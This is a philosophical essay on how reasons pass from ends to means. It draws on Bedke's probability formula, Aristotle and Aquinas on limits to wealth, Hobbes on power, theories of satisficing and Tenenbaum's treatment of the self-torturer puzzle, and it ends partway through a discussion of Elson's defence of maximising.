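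One objection concerns means that are poor but harmless. Suppose you could rescue someone from an island by taking a boat or by swimming for several exhausting hours. If the boat is better, the four principles need not give you any reason to swim in particular. Yet you surely have more reason to swim than to do nothing. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that "more reason" can mean two things. It can mean that swimming is preferable once we count all the reasons for and against each option. That is true, and the generic reason explains it, because doing nothing would go against your reason to take some means. Or it can mean that the reasons specifically in favour of swimming are stronger than those in favour of doing nothing. This assumes that there is a reason to swim, which is the point in dispute.

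Another objection is that a person who deliberately takes a poor means still seems to act for a reason. They answer with Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical story that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. It had decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, but none to choose one pile over the other. It could still have eaten either, because that was a way of eating a pile of hay. In the same way, the president could launch the missile for a reason (to end his headache) without having any reason to launch it.

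### Means to a means

If a reason passes from an end to a means, and in the same way from that means to further means, it can end up supporting an act that defeats the original end. Suppose you have a final reason to make your friend happy. Buying him a present would make him happy, stealing his money would let you buy the present, and killing him would let you steal his money. Your reason to make him happy would then give you a reason to kill him. Philosophers call this problem subversion.

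The steps need not be wicked. In an example by Ryan Millsap, someone has reason to bake a loaf *and* a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette, so he has reason to bake a loaf. One way to do that is to bake a giant loaf that uses up all the flour, but then he can't bake the cake.

Combining the weak principles for necessary and sufficient means has an even stranger result. Doing E counts as doing either E or some other thing F, so doing E-or-F is necessary for doing E. Doing F is sufficient for doing E-or-F. If you have a reason to do E, the principle for necessary means gives you a reason to do E-or-F, and the principle for sufficient means then gives you a reason to do F. Since F could be anything, having a reason to do one thing implies having a reason to do every other thing.

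Kiesewetter and Gertken avoid the conclusion that you have a reason to murder your friend by allowing only final reasons to pass to means. Your final reason here is to make him happy. Killing him is a means to getting his money but not to making him happy, so no reason passes to it. The same restriction handles the giant loaf example, because the reason to bake a loaf was itself instrumental.

It also prevents the double counting that Arbital warns against. If the baker wants the cake only for her daughter's party, the cake adds no reason to fetch the cocoa beyond the one the party gives her. Adding more steps between the shop and the party cannot strengthen that reason.

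### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, raises a doubt about the strong principle for necessary means. The principle seems plausible at first because, if nobody can do E without doing M, it is hard to see why there should be less reason to do M than to do E. In the example, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he ought to review it. He can't do so without accepting the invitation, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that she very probably will write it. Procrastinate seems to have less reason to accept than Dispatch has, and perhaps he ought to decline.

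Kiesewetter defends the "ought" principle against this kind of case. If Procrastinate ought to write the review and ought to decline the invitation, he ought to do two things that he can't do together. Someone who knew what he ought to do, and intended to do all of it, would have incompatible intentions. Kiesewetter concludes that Procrastinate ought to accept.

White, in *Transmission Failures*, replies with an example from Broome. You ought to see your doctor today, which means taking the day off work. But if you take the day off, you will sit at home feeling anxious and never go. White thinks you ought to go to work. This does not require you to intend two incompatible things, because you ought to go to work only if you will fail to see the doctor. If you firmly resolved to see her, it would no longer be true that you ought to go to work.

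Kiesewetter suggests that a conditional duty explains the appeal of the other view: you ought to make sure that, *if* you will not see the doctor, you do not take the day off. White replies that you also ought to make sure that, if you will not see the doctor, you wear a tinfoil hat. Seeing the doctor satisfies both conditionals, and both duties follow just from your duty to see her. So the conditional duty doesn't explain why wasting a day at home is worse than going to work.

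White's reply seems right, but it doesn't refute the weak principle. Procrastinate may have *some* reason to accept, since he might write the review after all. In *Normative Transmission and Necessary Means*, Green Werkmäster (2019) defends transmission against the objections that a necessary means may not be sufficient and that transmission gives people reasons to buy tickets to plays they don't intend to see. The professors' cases suggest that how much reason passes to a means depends on how likely it is to lead to the end.

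### Raising the chance of the end

Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, turns this into a formula. An action is a means to an end if it makes the end more likely than the worst available action would, where the worst action is the one that makes the end least likely. The reason that passes to it is

weight of the end × (chance of the end given the action − chance given the worst action).

Suppose the baker's end of having a cake this evening has a weight of 10, and she has three options.

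| Option | Chance of a cake | Reason passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the shop | 0.7 | 10 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 5 |
| Try a neighbour who is often out | 0.5 | 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3 |
| Watch television and hope the friend brings cocoa | 0.2 | 10 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0 |

Half the cake's weight as an end passes to the walk, and none passes to watching television, which leaves the chance at its minimum. The formula also makes the limit of strength exact. Two chances can't differ by more than 1, so an end with a weight of 10 passes at most 10 to a means. It passes the full 10 only if the means makes the end certain and the worst option makes it impossible.

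This ceiling depends on Bedke's decision to subtract one chance from the other. Stegenga, who also holds that means must make their ends more probable, points out that there are infinitely many ways to measure the increase, and he prefers one based on a ratio of likelihoods. A ratio can be greater than 1, so multiplying an end's weight by a ratio could give a result greater than that weight.

Bedke compares the action with the worst option because the other comparisons he tries give the wrong results. If we compared it with the present state of affairs, someone already taking the best means to her end would have no instrumental reason to carry on. If we compared it with the average of the alternatives, whether it counted as a means would depend too much on the better ones. Suppose Bedke's chance of finishing a paper is 0.5 if he goes to the park, 0.25 if he goes to the movies and 0.75 if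 he stays home. The average of the other two options is 0.5, so going to the park is not a means to finishing. But if the chance at home drops to 0.74, going to the park becomes a means, although his chance of finishing if he goes there is still 0.5. If we compared the action with zero, even the worst option would count as a means, as long as it left some chance of finishing.

Bedke's own choice, comparison with the worst option, has a drawback too. Suppose the baker could also throw away her eggs, which would make the cake impossible. The worst chance is now 0, so the walk gets 7, the neighbour gets 5 and watching television gets 2. Television now counts as a means to a cake because she could have done something worse. Bedke says this dependence on which options are available leaves him conflicted, and he ranks comparison with zero a close second. The dependence does not affect which option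 she has most reason to take, because all three amounts rise by 2 and the walk still leads the neighbour by 2. It does affect what a single figure such as 5 means, because that figure measures the walk only against the options she has.

The formula gives the two professors' reasons different weights. Suppose the review has a weight of 10 and is impossible if they decline. If accepting gives Procrastinate a 0.05 chance of writing it and Dispatch a 0.95 chance, Procrastinate's reason to accept has a weight of 0.5 and Dispatch's has a weight of 9.5. Bedke also allows a sequence of actions to count as an option. "Accept and write the review" would get the full 10 for Procrastinate as well, which may be what people mean when they insist that he ought to accept.

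Bedke's formula also deals with superfluous means, which cause trouble for the strong and weak principles about sufficient means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. Drug 2 would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. So giving Drug 2 would help cause the relief, but the relief will come without it. Even the slightest drawback seems enough to decide against giving Drug 2, which suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Necessary means can't be superfluous, since the end would not come about without them. On Bedke's formula, the chance of relief is 1 with or without Drug 2, so the reason to relieve the pain gives the doctor no reason to give Drug 2.

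This result depends on measuring how much an action raises the chance of the end, rather than how likely the action is to help bring the end about. Niko Kolodny has proposed a principle that uses the second measure. Bedke tests it on a case in which a nuclear warhead is approaching and someone has already fired an interceptor, which has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. You can fire a second interceptor, which raises the overall chance to 0.75, or send a pulse, which raises it to 0.7. The second interceptor can help only if the first one misses, so it has a 0.25 chance of stopping the warhead. The pulse would arrive before the first interceptor and has a 0.4 chance of stopping the warhead. Kolodny's principle therefore favors the pulse, yet you clearly have more reason to fire the second interceptor. Kolodny could avoid the problem by reading "helps" very broadly, as Bedke admits, but then the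 two principles may no longer differ.

### A means that serves several ends

So far, each means has served one end. Bedke imagines Alice, who has two independent ends and must choose between two actions. One raises the chance of her first end by 0.5 and of her second by 0.99. The other raises the chance of each by 0.5. Alice has more reason to do the first. If each end has a weight of 10, and we multiply each weight by the increase in chance and add the results, the first action gets 5 + 9.9 = 14.9 and the second gets 5 + 5 = 10.

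The first action therefore has more reason behind it than either of Alice's ends does alone. Each end still passes on less than its own weight, so neither exceeds its ceiling. The ceiling for the action as a whole is the combined weight of all the ends it serves, which here is 20. Suppose the baker also needs milk for breakfast, an end of weight 4, and can get it only by walking to the shop, which is sure to have some. The walk gets 5 from the cake and 4 from the milk, for a total of 9. If we saw her set out in heavy rain and knew only about the cake, we might think she was taking the cake too seriously. Useful things such as money serve so many ends that people can have more reason to get them than to pursue any one of those ends.

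Reasons against an action can pass in the same way. Bedke uses the term "anti-end" for something a person has reason to prevent. An anti-end passes negative weight to whatever makes it more likely. On his formula, the president's headache passes a little reason to the missile launch, as Schroeder would expect, but hundreds of thousands of deaths count against the launch.

Bedke warns that adding up the support an act gets from each end it serves may not always work. Staying home might make him more likely to finish his paper and more likely to grade his students' papers, although he probably can't do both. It might also make him more likely to have dinner and to listen to music, which go well together. Even if the separate increases are the same for both pairs, staying home does more to raise the chance of achieving both ends in the second pair. But this matters only if achieving both ends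 is worth more or less than the sum of their separate weights. Otherwise, the expected total is the same whether or not the ends are achieved together.

### Acting for the sake of the end

None of these principles depends on what the person intends. White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, thinks this is a mistake. In his example, he has a free afternoon and could visit his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worth doing, but he has time for only one. He must cross the river to visit Gilly, so under a principle about necessary means, he has a reason to cross it. Yet if he has decided to see the exhibition, crossing the river would be pointless.

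Kolodny and John Brunero explain this by treating the intention as evidence. Someone on his way to the exhibition is unlikely to end up at Gilly's house, so crossing the river is unlikely to do any good. White objects that people could then strengthen their reasons for taking certain means just by choosing an end, even if they chose the worse one. The same objection applies to Bedke's formula. Suppose visiting Gilly has a weight of 10 and the exhibition has a weight of 4. If White is determined to see the exhibition, walking south might raise his chance of seeing it from 0 to 0.9, while walking north raises his chance of visiting Gilly only from 0 to 0.1. Walking south then scores 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and walking north scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, although he has much more reason to visit Gilly. Bedke could reply that "walk north and visit Gilly" is also an option, which scores the full 10.

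White's solution is that his reason to visit Gilly gives him a reason to *cross the river in order to visit Gilly*, rather than a reason to cross the river. He compares this to a meeting that starts at nine, which gives you a reason to arrive shortly before nine. If you do, you will have arrived before noon. But arriving at eleven, which is also before noon, would not comply with that reason.

For means that are not strictly necessary, White starts from a whole course of action that would be sufficient for the end. White holds that a person has a reason to take each step in it, in order to achieve the end by that course, unless the person could leave the step out and achieve the end equally well, which would make it superfluous. Without this condition, White's reason to give a toast at his brother's wedding would wrongly count as a reason to do the Worm on the dance floor afterwards, because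 giving a speech and then doing the Worm is, strictly speaking, sufficient for giving the toast.

An objection comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on assisted dying. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. Thomson argues that whether the doctor may give it depends on the patient's condition and wishes, even if the doctor privately wants revenge for an old slight. White replies that the doctor has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain, whatever she intends, and that if she gives it out of revenge, she has not done what that reason supported. This is consistent, but it is an odd description of a doctor who has given the patient what he needed. We can keep White's condition about superfluous steps even if we reject his view of the doctor, because whether a step is superfluous does not depend on anyone's intention.

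That condition is what matters for overshoot, which is doing more for the sake of an end than the end calls for. It agrees with Price's point about the baker's spare tins. If one tin is certain to be enough, the cake gives her no reason for or against buying a second. But as with Drug 2, the slightest drawback is then enough reason not to.

In a real kitchen, one tin is rarely certain to be enough, because she might spill it or burn the first cake. Suppose the chance of a good cake is 0.95 with one tin, 0.98 with two and 0.981 with three. On Bedke's formula, buying two tins instead of one adds 0.3 to the reason for the purchase, and buying a third adds only 0.01. The price of the third tin would almost certainly outweigh that. But if tins were free and took up no room, the cake would still give her a reason to take a fourth if it raised the chance at all.

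## Ends with a stopping point and ends without one

In *The Politics*, Aristotle argued that an end limits how much of a means it requires. He was asking whether running a household is the same as making money, and he thought people who confuse the two no longer know when they have enough.

### Household wealth as a set of tools

Aristotle argues that a household needs only a limited amount of property, because property is a set of tools for running it. A pilot needs a rudder and a weaver needs a shuttle, but no craft needs tools without limit, "either in number or size". The limit on property is the amount that a good life requires. Aristotle is disagreeing with the Athenian statesman Solon, who had written in a poem that there is no fixed bound to riches.

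Aristotle traces the habit of piling up money to the way exchange developed. People can wear a shoe or trade it. At first they bartered only for what they needed, such as wine for corn. As they came to import goods from further away, they began to use coins, and some of them learned to trade for profit. Such a trader starts with coins and aims at more coins. Aristotle doubts that coins alone are wealth, since Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold, had plenty of gold and nothing to eat.

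Aristotle states the general principle in a comparison with medicine. Doctors pursue health without limit, and every art aims to achieve its end "to the uttermost", but the means are limited, "for the end is always the limit". The head of a household wants a limited amount of wealth because he wants it as a means, while the moneymaker wants it as an end and so pursues it without limit. Both activities use money, so people easily mistake one for the other.

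Aristotle also thinks that people hoard because they care about living rather than living well. Their desires are unlimited, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the principle. Someone who wants endless bodily pleasure may want money only as a means to it, but his end does not seem to limit how much money he wants. The principle therefore needs the condition that, beyond some point, more of the means no longer serves the end.

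### How an unlimited end can limit its means

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas explains how health can limit treatment even though doctors pursue health itself without limit. In *Of The Principal Act Of Charity, Which Is To Love*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he distinguishes a measure, such as health, from the things we measure by it, such as medicine. The doctor makes the patient as healthy as he can, because no degree of health is excessive. But he gives only as much medicine as health requires, and too much is as wrong as too little.

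Suppose one spoonful of a medicine would bring a patient's health to 80 on a scale of 100, two would bring it to 95, and three would bring it back down to 80. A doctor who wants the patient to be as healthy as possible has to give two. A doctor who would settle for 80 could give one, two or three. In this case, pursuing health without limit determines the dose more exactly than settling for 80 does.

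This works because the third spoonful does harm. In a later book of the *Politics*, Aristotle says that too much of any useful thing must either harm its owner or be of no use. He exempts goods of the soul, such as courage and justice, because having more of them is always better. The end gives a reason to stop if the excess does harm, but if the excess is merely useless, as with the baker's spare tins, the end gives no reason either to go on or to stop.

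Aristotle does not allow for the possibility that more of a useful thing always helps a little. This is a reasonable omission for rudders, because a big enough rudder would make the ship harder to steer. Money is harder to fit into his scheme, because it has more uses than any other tool, and he remarks early in the *Politics* that a tool is best when it has one use rather than many. A farmer has no use for surplus ploughs as ploughs, but he can always spend surplus money on something else. He has enough money only when more would not help with any of his ends.

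Aquinas applies the principle to riches in *Question 30. Concupiscence* (New Advent). He says that people who make riches their end want to be as rich as possible, while people who want riches for the necessities of life want a finite amount. In *Of The Vices Opposed To Liberality*, he defines covetousness as "immoderate love of possessing" and says that the right amount is what a man needs to live in keeping with his condition of life. He also objects to hoarding because one person cannot have too much without another having too little. This objection would also limit how much a rich man may keep, but because of his neighbours' needs rather than his own end.

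A note in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English translation of another work by Aquinas, adds that someone who desires wealth as a final end will "stick at nothing that can safely procure it". This follows only if wealth is their sole final end. A merchant might want as much money as possible and still refuse to cheat, because she also values honest dealing for its own sake.

### What sets the limit on wealth

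Scholars disagree about where Aristotle's limit comes from. DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, discusses S. Todd Lowry's view that it operates as long as people seek money only to buy goods they will use. DesRoches objects that this makes the limit depend on what a person happens to choose. On his reading, the limit comes from the good life and applies to everyone capable of living it, which for Aristotle meant free adult men. The same limit applies to a virtuous head of a household, who keeps within it, and to a bad one, who may exceed it.

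This seems right as an account of Aristotle. He writes that all wealth must in one way have a limit, although moneymakers hoard without one. This makes sense only if the limit applies even to people who ignore it. DesRoches also argues against the historian Joel Kaye, who thinks Aristotle saw no natural limit to the desire for riches. They may disagree less than they seem to, because people can have an unlimited desire for riches even if their need for them is limited.

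Lowry's version is more useful, though, for understanding the relation between means and ends in general. A miser who wants money for its own sake and keeps collecting it has coherent attitudes. If he has gone wrong, it is in choosing a bad end rather than in taking more of a means than his end calls for.

Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, ties wealth even more closely to the good life, arguing that for Aristotle possessions count as wealth only when someone uses them in a life of virtuous activity. The owner of money must first exchange it for something useful and then use that thing well. On this account, coins that never contribute to a good life are not wealth, so a hoard of them is not an excess of wealth.

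Making a great deal of money need not be a mistake, however. Aristotle tells a story about the philosopher Thales, whose critics said his poverty showed that philosophy was useless. Thales foresaw a large olive harvest, hired all the olive presses in Chios and Miletus cheaply during the winter, and rented them out at harvest time at whatever price he liked. His profits alone would not have distinguished him from a moneymaker, but Thakkar thinks Aristotle approves because Thales was using the money to make a point about philosophy.

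Thakkar also considers what would happen if the rulers of a city mistook wealth for the common good. Aristotle's chain of crafts runs from bridle-making to war, and Thakkar extends it through peace and leisure to virtuous activity. If virtuous activity is the final end, a city needs only a limited number of bridles. But if the rulers' final end is to make the city richer, they will want every craft to add to its wealth, and bridle-makers should keep making bridles as long as they sell at a profit. Thakkar thinks Aristotle's premises lead to this criticism of whole societies, but that Aristotle never made it because he thought of a city mainly as an arrangement of offices.

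DesRoches gives another reason why endless moneymaking is incompatible with a good life: it takes up the leisure people need for friendship. Whether the end itself sets this limit depends on what the end includes. If a man's end is a good life, and friends are part of a good life, then his end already rules out spending every waking hour on trade. If his end is only a well-stocked house, the limit comes from his friendships, which he values separately. An end that includes more can set more limits by itself, but partly because it already contains the things that would otherwise compete with it.

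### Threshold ends and open-ended ends

A threshold end is one that a person can fully achieve, after which nothing more counts towards it. An open-ended end is one of which more is always better, so nobody ever fully achieves it. Suppose the baker needs £200 for a new oven and sells cakes at a profit of £10 each. Her end is a threshold end, and she can achieve it with twenty cakes, which take one kilogram of cocoa at 50 grams per cake. The limit on the money she needs therefore limits how many cakes she needs to bake, and so how much cocoa she needs. If she is instead raising as much as she can for a hospital, her end is open-ended, and she has a reason to bake the twenty-first cake and every cake after that.

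An end without a stopping point leaves the amount of a means unlimited only if more of the means keeps producing more of the end. Cakes keep producing money for the hospital as long as there are customers, but medicine soon stops producing health. So the doctor gives a finite dose, even though health, as Aristotle describes it, is an end without a stopping point. The difference between the household and the moneymaker is therefore not quite the same as the difference between ends with a stopping point and ends without one.

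Threshold ends can also recur. Aquinas says that nobody wants an infinite amount of food, but that people can want food again and again because its effects don't last. Each dinner is a threshold end. Someone who cooks each dinner as it comes never needs to cook more than one dinner's worth of food at a time. But if she tries to store food for all her future dinners now, it's much less clear how much she needs, because she doesn't know how long she will live or how much of the food will rot.

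### Hobbes on keeping what one has

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that this concern for the future shapes most of what people do. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people act to secure a contented life as well as to obtain one, and so they all seek "power after power" until they die. He defines power as a person's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", and his examples include riches, reputation and friends. By this definition power is a means, so we might expect the end to limit how much of it people want.

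Hobbes denies this even though he allows that a man might be content with moderate power. His reason is that such a man "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he already has without acquiring more. A modest life is a threshold end, and he may have reached it. But he can't be certain of keeping it, and each additional ally or store of grain might make it a little safer.

This is the most serious objection to the idea that a threshold end limits the amount of its means. It is easy to confuse with Hobbes's claim in the same chapter that once kings have secured their power with laws and wars, they begin to desire something new, such as fame, ease or admiration. That claim may explain why people never stop striving, but it doesn't show that any one end is without a limit, because each new desire is a new end.

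Rivalry makes the problem worse. Hobbes thinks that without a government to keep the peace, the most reasonable way to be safe is to master as many people as possible until nobody else is strong enough to be a danger. He says this is no more than survival requires. He also says that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it "farther than their security requires", which implies that security does set a limit. But the limit depends on how strong everyone else is. Suppose two neighbouring lords each feel safe only with 10 per cent more soldiers than the other. If one has 100, the other wants 110, so the first wants 121, and then the second wants about 133. Each has a threshold end, but they can't both reach it, and each raises the other's threshold by trying. A government strong enough to protect them both would let them stop adding soldiers.

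### How many checks are enough

Uncertainty can remove the limit even when there are no rivals. Suppose the baker's cake is worth 100 to her and has an 8 per cent chance of failing because of a mistake, such as a wrong oven setting. Each time she checks everything again, she can correct any mistake she finds, which halves the remaining chance of failure. The gain from a check is 100 times the reduction in that chance. The last column of the table supposes that she also loses 0.6, on the same scale, each time she checks.

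| Checks made | Chance of failure | Gain from the latest check | Total gain minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4% | 4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2% | 2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1% | 1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.25 | 4.75 |

The gain from the *n*th check is 8/2ⁿ, which shrinks but never reaches zero. If the baker loses nothing by checking, she therefore always has a reason to check again, even though a cake is a threshold end. If each check loses her 0.6, she should stop after three, because the fourth would gain her only 0.5.

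So wanting a good cake does not usually give her a reason to stop checking. The 0.6 she loses with each check is usually a loss to other things she values, such as time with her friend. But if she has to open the oven each time, and the lost heat makes the cake worse by 0.6, she should stop after three checks for the sake of the cake itself. This is Aristotle's case of a useful thing that does harm in excess. If checking does the cake no harm and she cares about nothing else, she has no reason to stop.

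She could avoid this result by aiming only to be 99 per cent sure of the cake. Three checks would then be enough, even if further checks took no time or effort. This would be satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. But someone who wants a cake doesn't ordinarily want only a 99 per cent chance of one.

The difference between the two kinds of end still matters under uncertainty. However many times the baker checks, the gains can't total more than 8, because the chance of failure can't fall below zero, so any fixed cost per check will stop her eventually. If a check costs 0.1, she should stop after six, and if it costs 0.01, after nine. The result does not depend on the halving. Whatever pattern the gains followed, at most 13 checks could each gain more than 0.6, since 14 would gain more than 8 in total.

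Raising money for the hospital is different. If each cake is worth 10 to her for what it brings the hospital, and the time and trouble of baking it are a burden of 6, the hundredth cake is as worthwhile as the first. She'll stop only when she runs out of customers, or when she becomes so tired that the burden of baking another cake is more than 10.

A more important end justifies more checking, but not proportionally more. If the cake were worth 10,000 instead of 100, and each check still cost 0.6, the baker should stop after ten checks instead of three. Hobbes's lords have less reason to stop than the baker does, because power is useful for more than protecting what they have. Another hundred soldiers might add almost nothing to a lord's safety but still help him get whatever he wants next.

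## When to stop: maximising, satisficing and aims that are not fully specified

The baker who kept checking her cake stopped when another check would have left her worse off. She was following expected-utility maximisation, the standard theory of rational choice in economics. Utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, so she continues with a task only while no other action would be better.

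A maximiser asks whether more work on the cake would be worth what she would give up, rather than whether it is good enough. Her stopping point therefore depends on the rest of her life as well as on the cake, and she will stop sooner on an evening when friends are waiting.

### Good enough as a way of saving effort

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people seldom know enough to maximise. They don't know all their options or how likely each outcome is, and finding out takes time. He suggested that they instead set an aspiration level, which is the least they will accept, and take the first option that reaches it. He called this satisficing.

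Suppose the baker is selling her old oven. One buyer comes each evening and makes an offer, earlier offers stay open, and each visit costs her £2 in lost time. The offers are £35, £62, £71, £84 and £97. If her aspiration level is £60, she sells to the second buyer and has £58 left after two visits. If it is £80, she sells to the fourth and has £76 left. On the second evening, she cannot know that waiting will leave her with more money.

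Now suppose she knows that each offer is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100. We can then work out how well each aspiration level does on average.

| Aspiration level | Chance that an offer reaches it | Average visits | Average price | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | 0.4 | 2.5 | £80 | £75 |
| £80 | 0.2 | 5 | £90 | £80 |
| £90 | 0.1 | 10 | £95 | £75 |
| £95 | 0.05 | 20 | £97.50 | £57.50 |

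The best level is £80. Once she has an offer of £80, the next buyer has a one-in-five chance of beating it, by £10 on average. Another visit is therefore worth £2, which is what it costs.

So a maximiser who knew the odds would also stop at the first offer above a fixed level, and an observer couldn't tell her from a satisficer. The maximiser calculates that level, while Simon's satisficer learns it from experience, raising it when good offers come easily and lowering it when they don't. This kind of satisficing is a way of coping with ignorance and effort, so it gives the baker no reason to take £62 if she can have £97 at no extra cost.

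### Taking less than the best

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that a person can rationally turn down something better even when she knows about it and could have it without giving anything up. In one of his examples, someone who has had a good lunch declines an afternoon snack. He would enjoy it and isn't worried about his health, but he feels fine as he is. Slote thinks this moderation can be rational in itself, not just as a way to save effort or avoid some later harm.

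David Schmidtz replied that satisficing on one aim makes sense because it serves a person's aims as a whole. Someone looking for a house may settle for one that is good enough, because more searching would take time from her work and her family. But if she can see two houses side by side and nothing else is at stake, being good enough doesn't explain why she would choose the worse one, since the better one is good enough too.

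Schmidtz seems right about the oven. If the baker has offers of £80 and £97 and takes the £80, we look for some further reason, such as sympathy for the buyer. The snack is harder because it depends on what the man wants. If he wanted only to stop being hungry, lunch already achieved his end. If he also wants as much pleasure as possible, it is hard to see why he would refuse the snack. Slote's example is therefore most convincing if the man has a threshold end, but then the snack isn't better by the standard of that end.

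### The cake and the radio

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks maximising is the wrong ideal even for someone with unlimited time to think. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum (2023) describes spacing out on a subway ride to work. At every moment he could have graded a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If he ought to have maximised utility at each moment, he probably fell short many times. Yet he was riding the subway to get to work, and he did that perfectly well.

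Tenenbaum's "extended theory of rationality" starts from what people are doing over time instead of from their preferences or intentions at a moment. Rational people derive one action from another. Someone might make batter, for example, because she is making a cake. The theory's only principle for deriving actions is that a person pursuing an end should pursue sufficient means to it. He argues that this principle also rules out pursuing ends that can't be achieved together. Someone devoted to singing who then takes up marathon running can't both sing as much as possible and run as well as possible. She must revise at least one of these ends, but the theory doesn't settle which one, or how.

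Most ends leave a lot open. Someone writing a book usually hasn't settled exactly how good or how long it must be, or when it must be finished. Tenenbaum calls such ends indeterminate and thinks nearly all our ends are like this. Suppose he is baking a cake. He turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a while, and then measures the flour. Listening to the radio is not a means to the cake, but the cake still limits how long he can listen, because the eggs will eventually turn to mush. Another millisecond of listening makes no difference to the cake, so if he enjoys the radio, he may prefer at every moment to go on listening. If he always acts on that preference, he will never bake the cake.

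Tenenbaum denies that there is an exact last moment at which he could stop listening and still bake an acceptable cake, or at least one that he could know. But there are many moments at which he has clearly listened for a reasonable time and clearly has enough time left to bake. He acts rationally if he stops at any of these. From the principle of sufficient means, Tenenbaum therefore derives

- permissions *not* to take the option he most prefers at a given moment, so that he can pursue the end, and
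- a requirement to use some of these permissions.

The requirement applies to the whole afternoon, not to any particular moment in it. He could act rationally at every moment by listening a little longer and still be irrational over the afternoon because he never baked the cake. Tenenbaum calls this the nonsupervenience thesis: whether someone is rational over a period does not depend only on whether he is rational at each moment in it.

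A stricter theory might require him to stop at the moment that gives him the most radio time while still leaving enough for the cake. Tenenbaum objects that this would require him to pursue "something beyond the sufficient means to my end". He wants a cake and some time with the radio, but he has not adopted the further end of getting the best combination of the two. Tenenbaum holds that a theory of means and ends should not prescribe what people care about. If it allows someone to prefer the destruction of the university to scratching his finger, it should also allow someone to want a cake without settling exactly what would count as an acceptable one.

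Someone who wants both to bake and to listen to the radio has no best way to combine the two, because he could always listen for one more millisecond. Tenenbaum therefore treats satisficing as an ideal, not a concession to human limits.

This doesn't mean that he agrees with Slote. Tenenbaum thinks that most ends can be achieved in better and worse ways. A straw house might be acceptable, but a builder who can choose between straw, sticks and bricks must choose bricks if the choice affects none of her other ends. If it does affect them, she may settle for any acceptable house. So the limit that Tenenbaum finds in an end is narrower than the phrase "sufficient means" suggests, because it lets people stop short of the best only for the sake of another end.

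### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum's main argument against maximising uses a puzzle from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). Someone wears a device that passes an electric current through her body, and she can never take it off. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Each week she may turn it up one setting, but never down, and she receives $10,000 for each turn. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but the high settings are agonising.

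At every setting she seems to have good reason to turn the dial, since she gets the money and feels no worse. But if she keeps turning it, she will end up in agony and would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. Her preferences are therefore circular, because she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

Standard decision theory requires preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The self-torturer's preferences are circular, and no set of utilities can represent circular preferences, so she is irrational on this theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman object in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that her preferences seem quite ordinary. Most people would accept a large sum for a barely noticeable increase in pain, and most would refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony.

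Defenders of the standard theory can argue simply that one of her preferences must be mistaken. If a thousand turns leave her worse off, and the value of the whole series is the sum of the values of the turns, then at least one turn must make her worse off. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest how she might detect this. She tries the settings in different orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" otherwise, but call the next setting "slightly painful" only 96 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if she can't feel the difference when she turns the dial. Eventually the extra pain will outweigh the extra money, and she should stop there.

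Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels at the time, not about how often she would use certain words. They also give a similar case with no hidden differences to detect. Suppose every cigarette is equally enjoyable and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, someone who smokes 20,000 cigarettes has about an 86 per cent chance of getting cancer. Each choice is the same as the last, so a maximiser with stable preferences must either always smoke or never smoke. But it seems reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

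Tenenbaum and Raffman next consider a single choice. Barry has chronic back pain, which is as bad as one of the device's higher settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection, which will make his pain worse by an amount he can't detect. Surely he may accept. But suppose that the setting matching Barry's pain is the best one for the self-torturer, and that Barry has the same wealth and preferences as she would have there. Then a maximiser in his position must refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that a solution should let Barry take the money and still require the self-torturer to stop somewhere, a principle they call Non-Segmentation.

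Tenenbaum's theory satisfies it. The self-torturer wants money and also a relatively pain-free life, and her series of choices threatens that life. She may therefore stop at many different settings, though at each she would prefer to go one further, and she must stop at one of them before the pain becomes too great. Barry may take the money because one injection doesn't threaten his goal of a relatively pain-free life.

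### A best setting that nobody can locate

Elson defends maximising in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. He imagines a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall in ten hours. A cairn takes 15 stones, and each takes half an hour to move. The shepherd would rather watch television than move stones, so he should watch for two and a half hours and then start. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he must start. But Elson thinks there is still a last moment to start, as there would be for the man with the radio.

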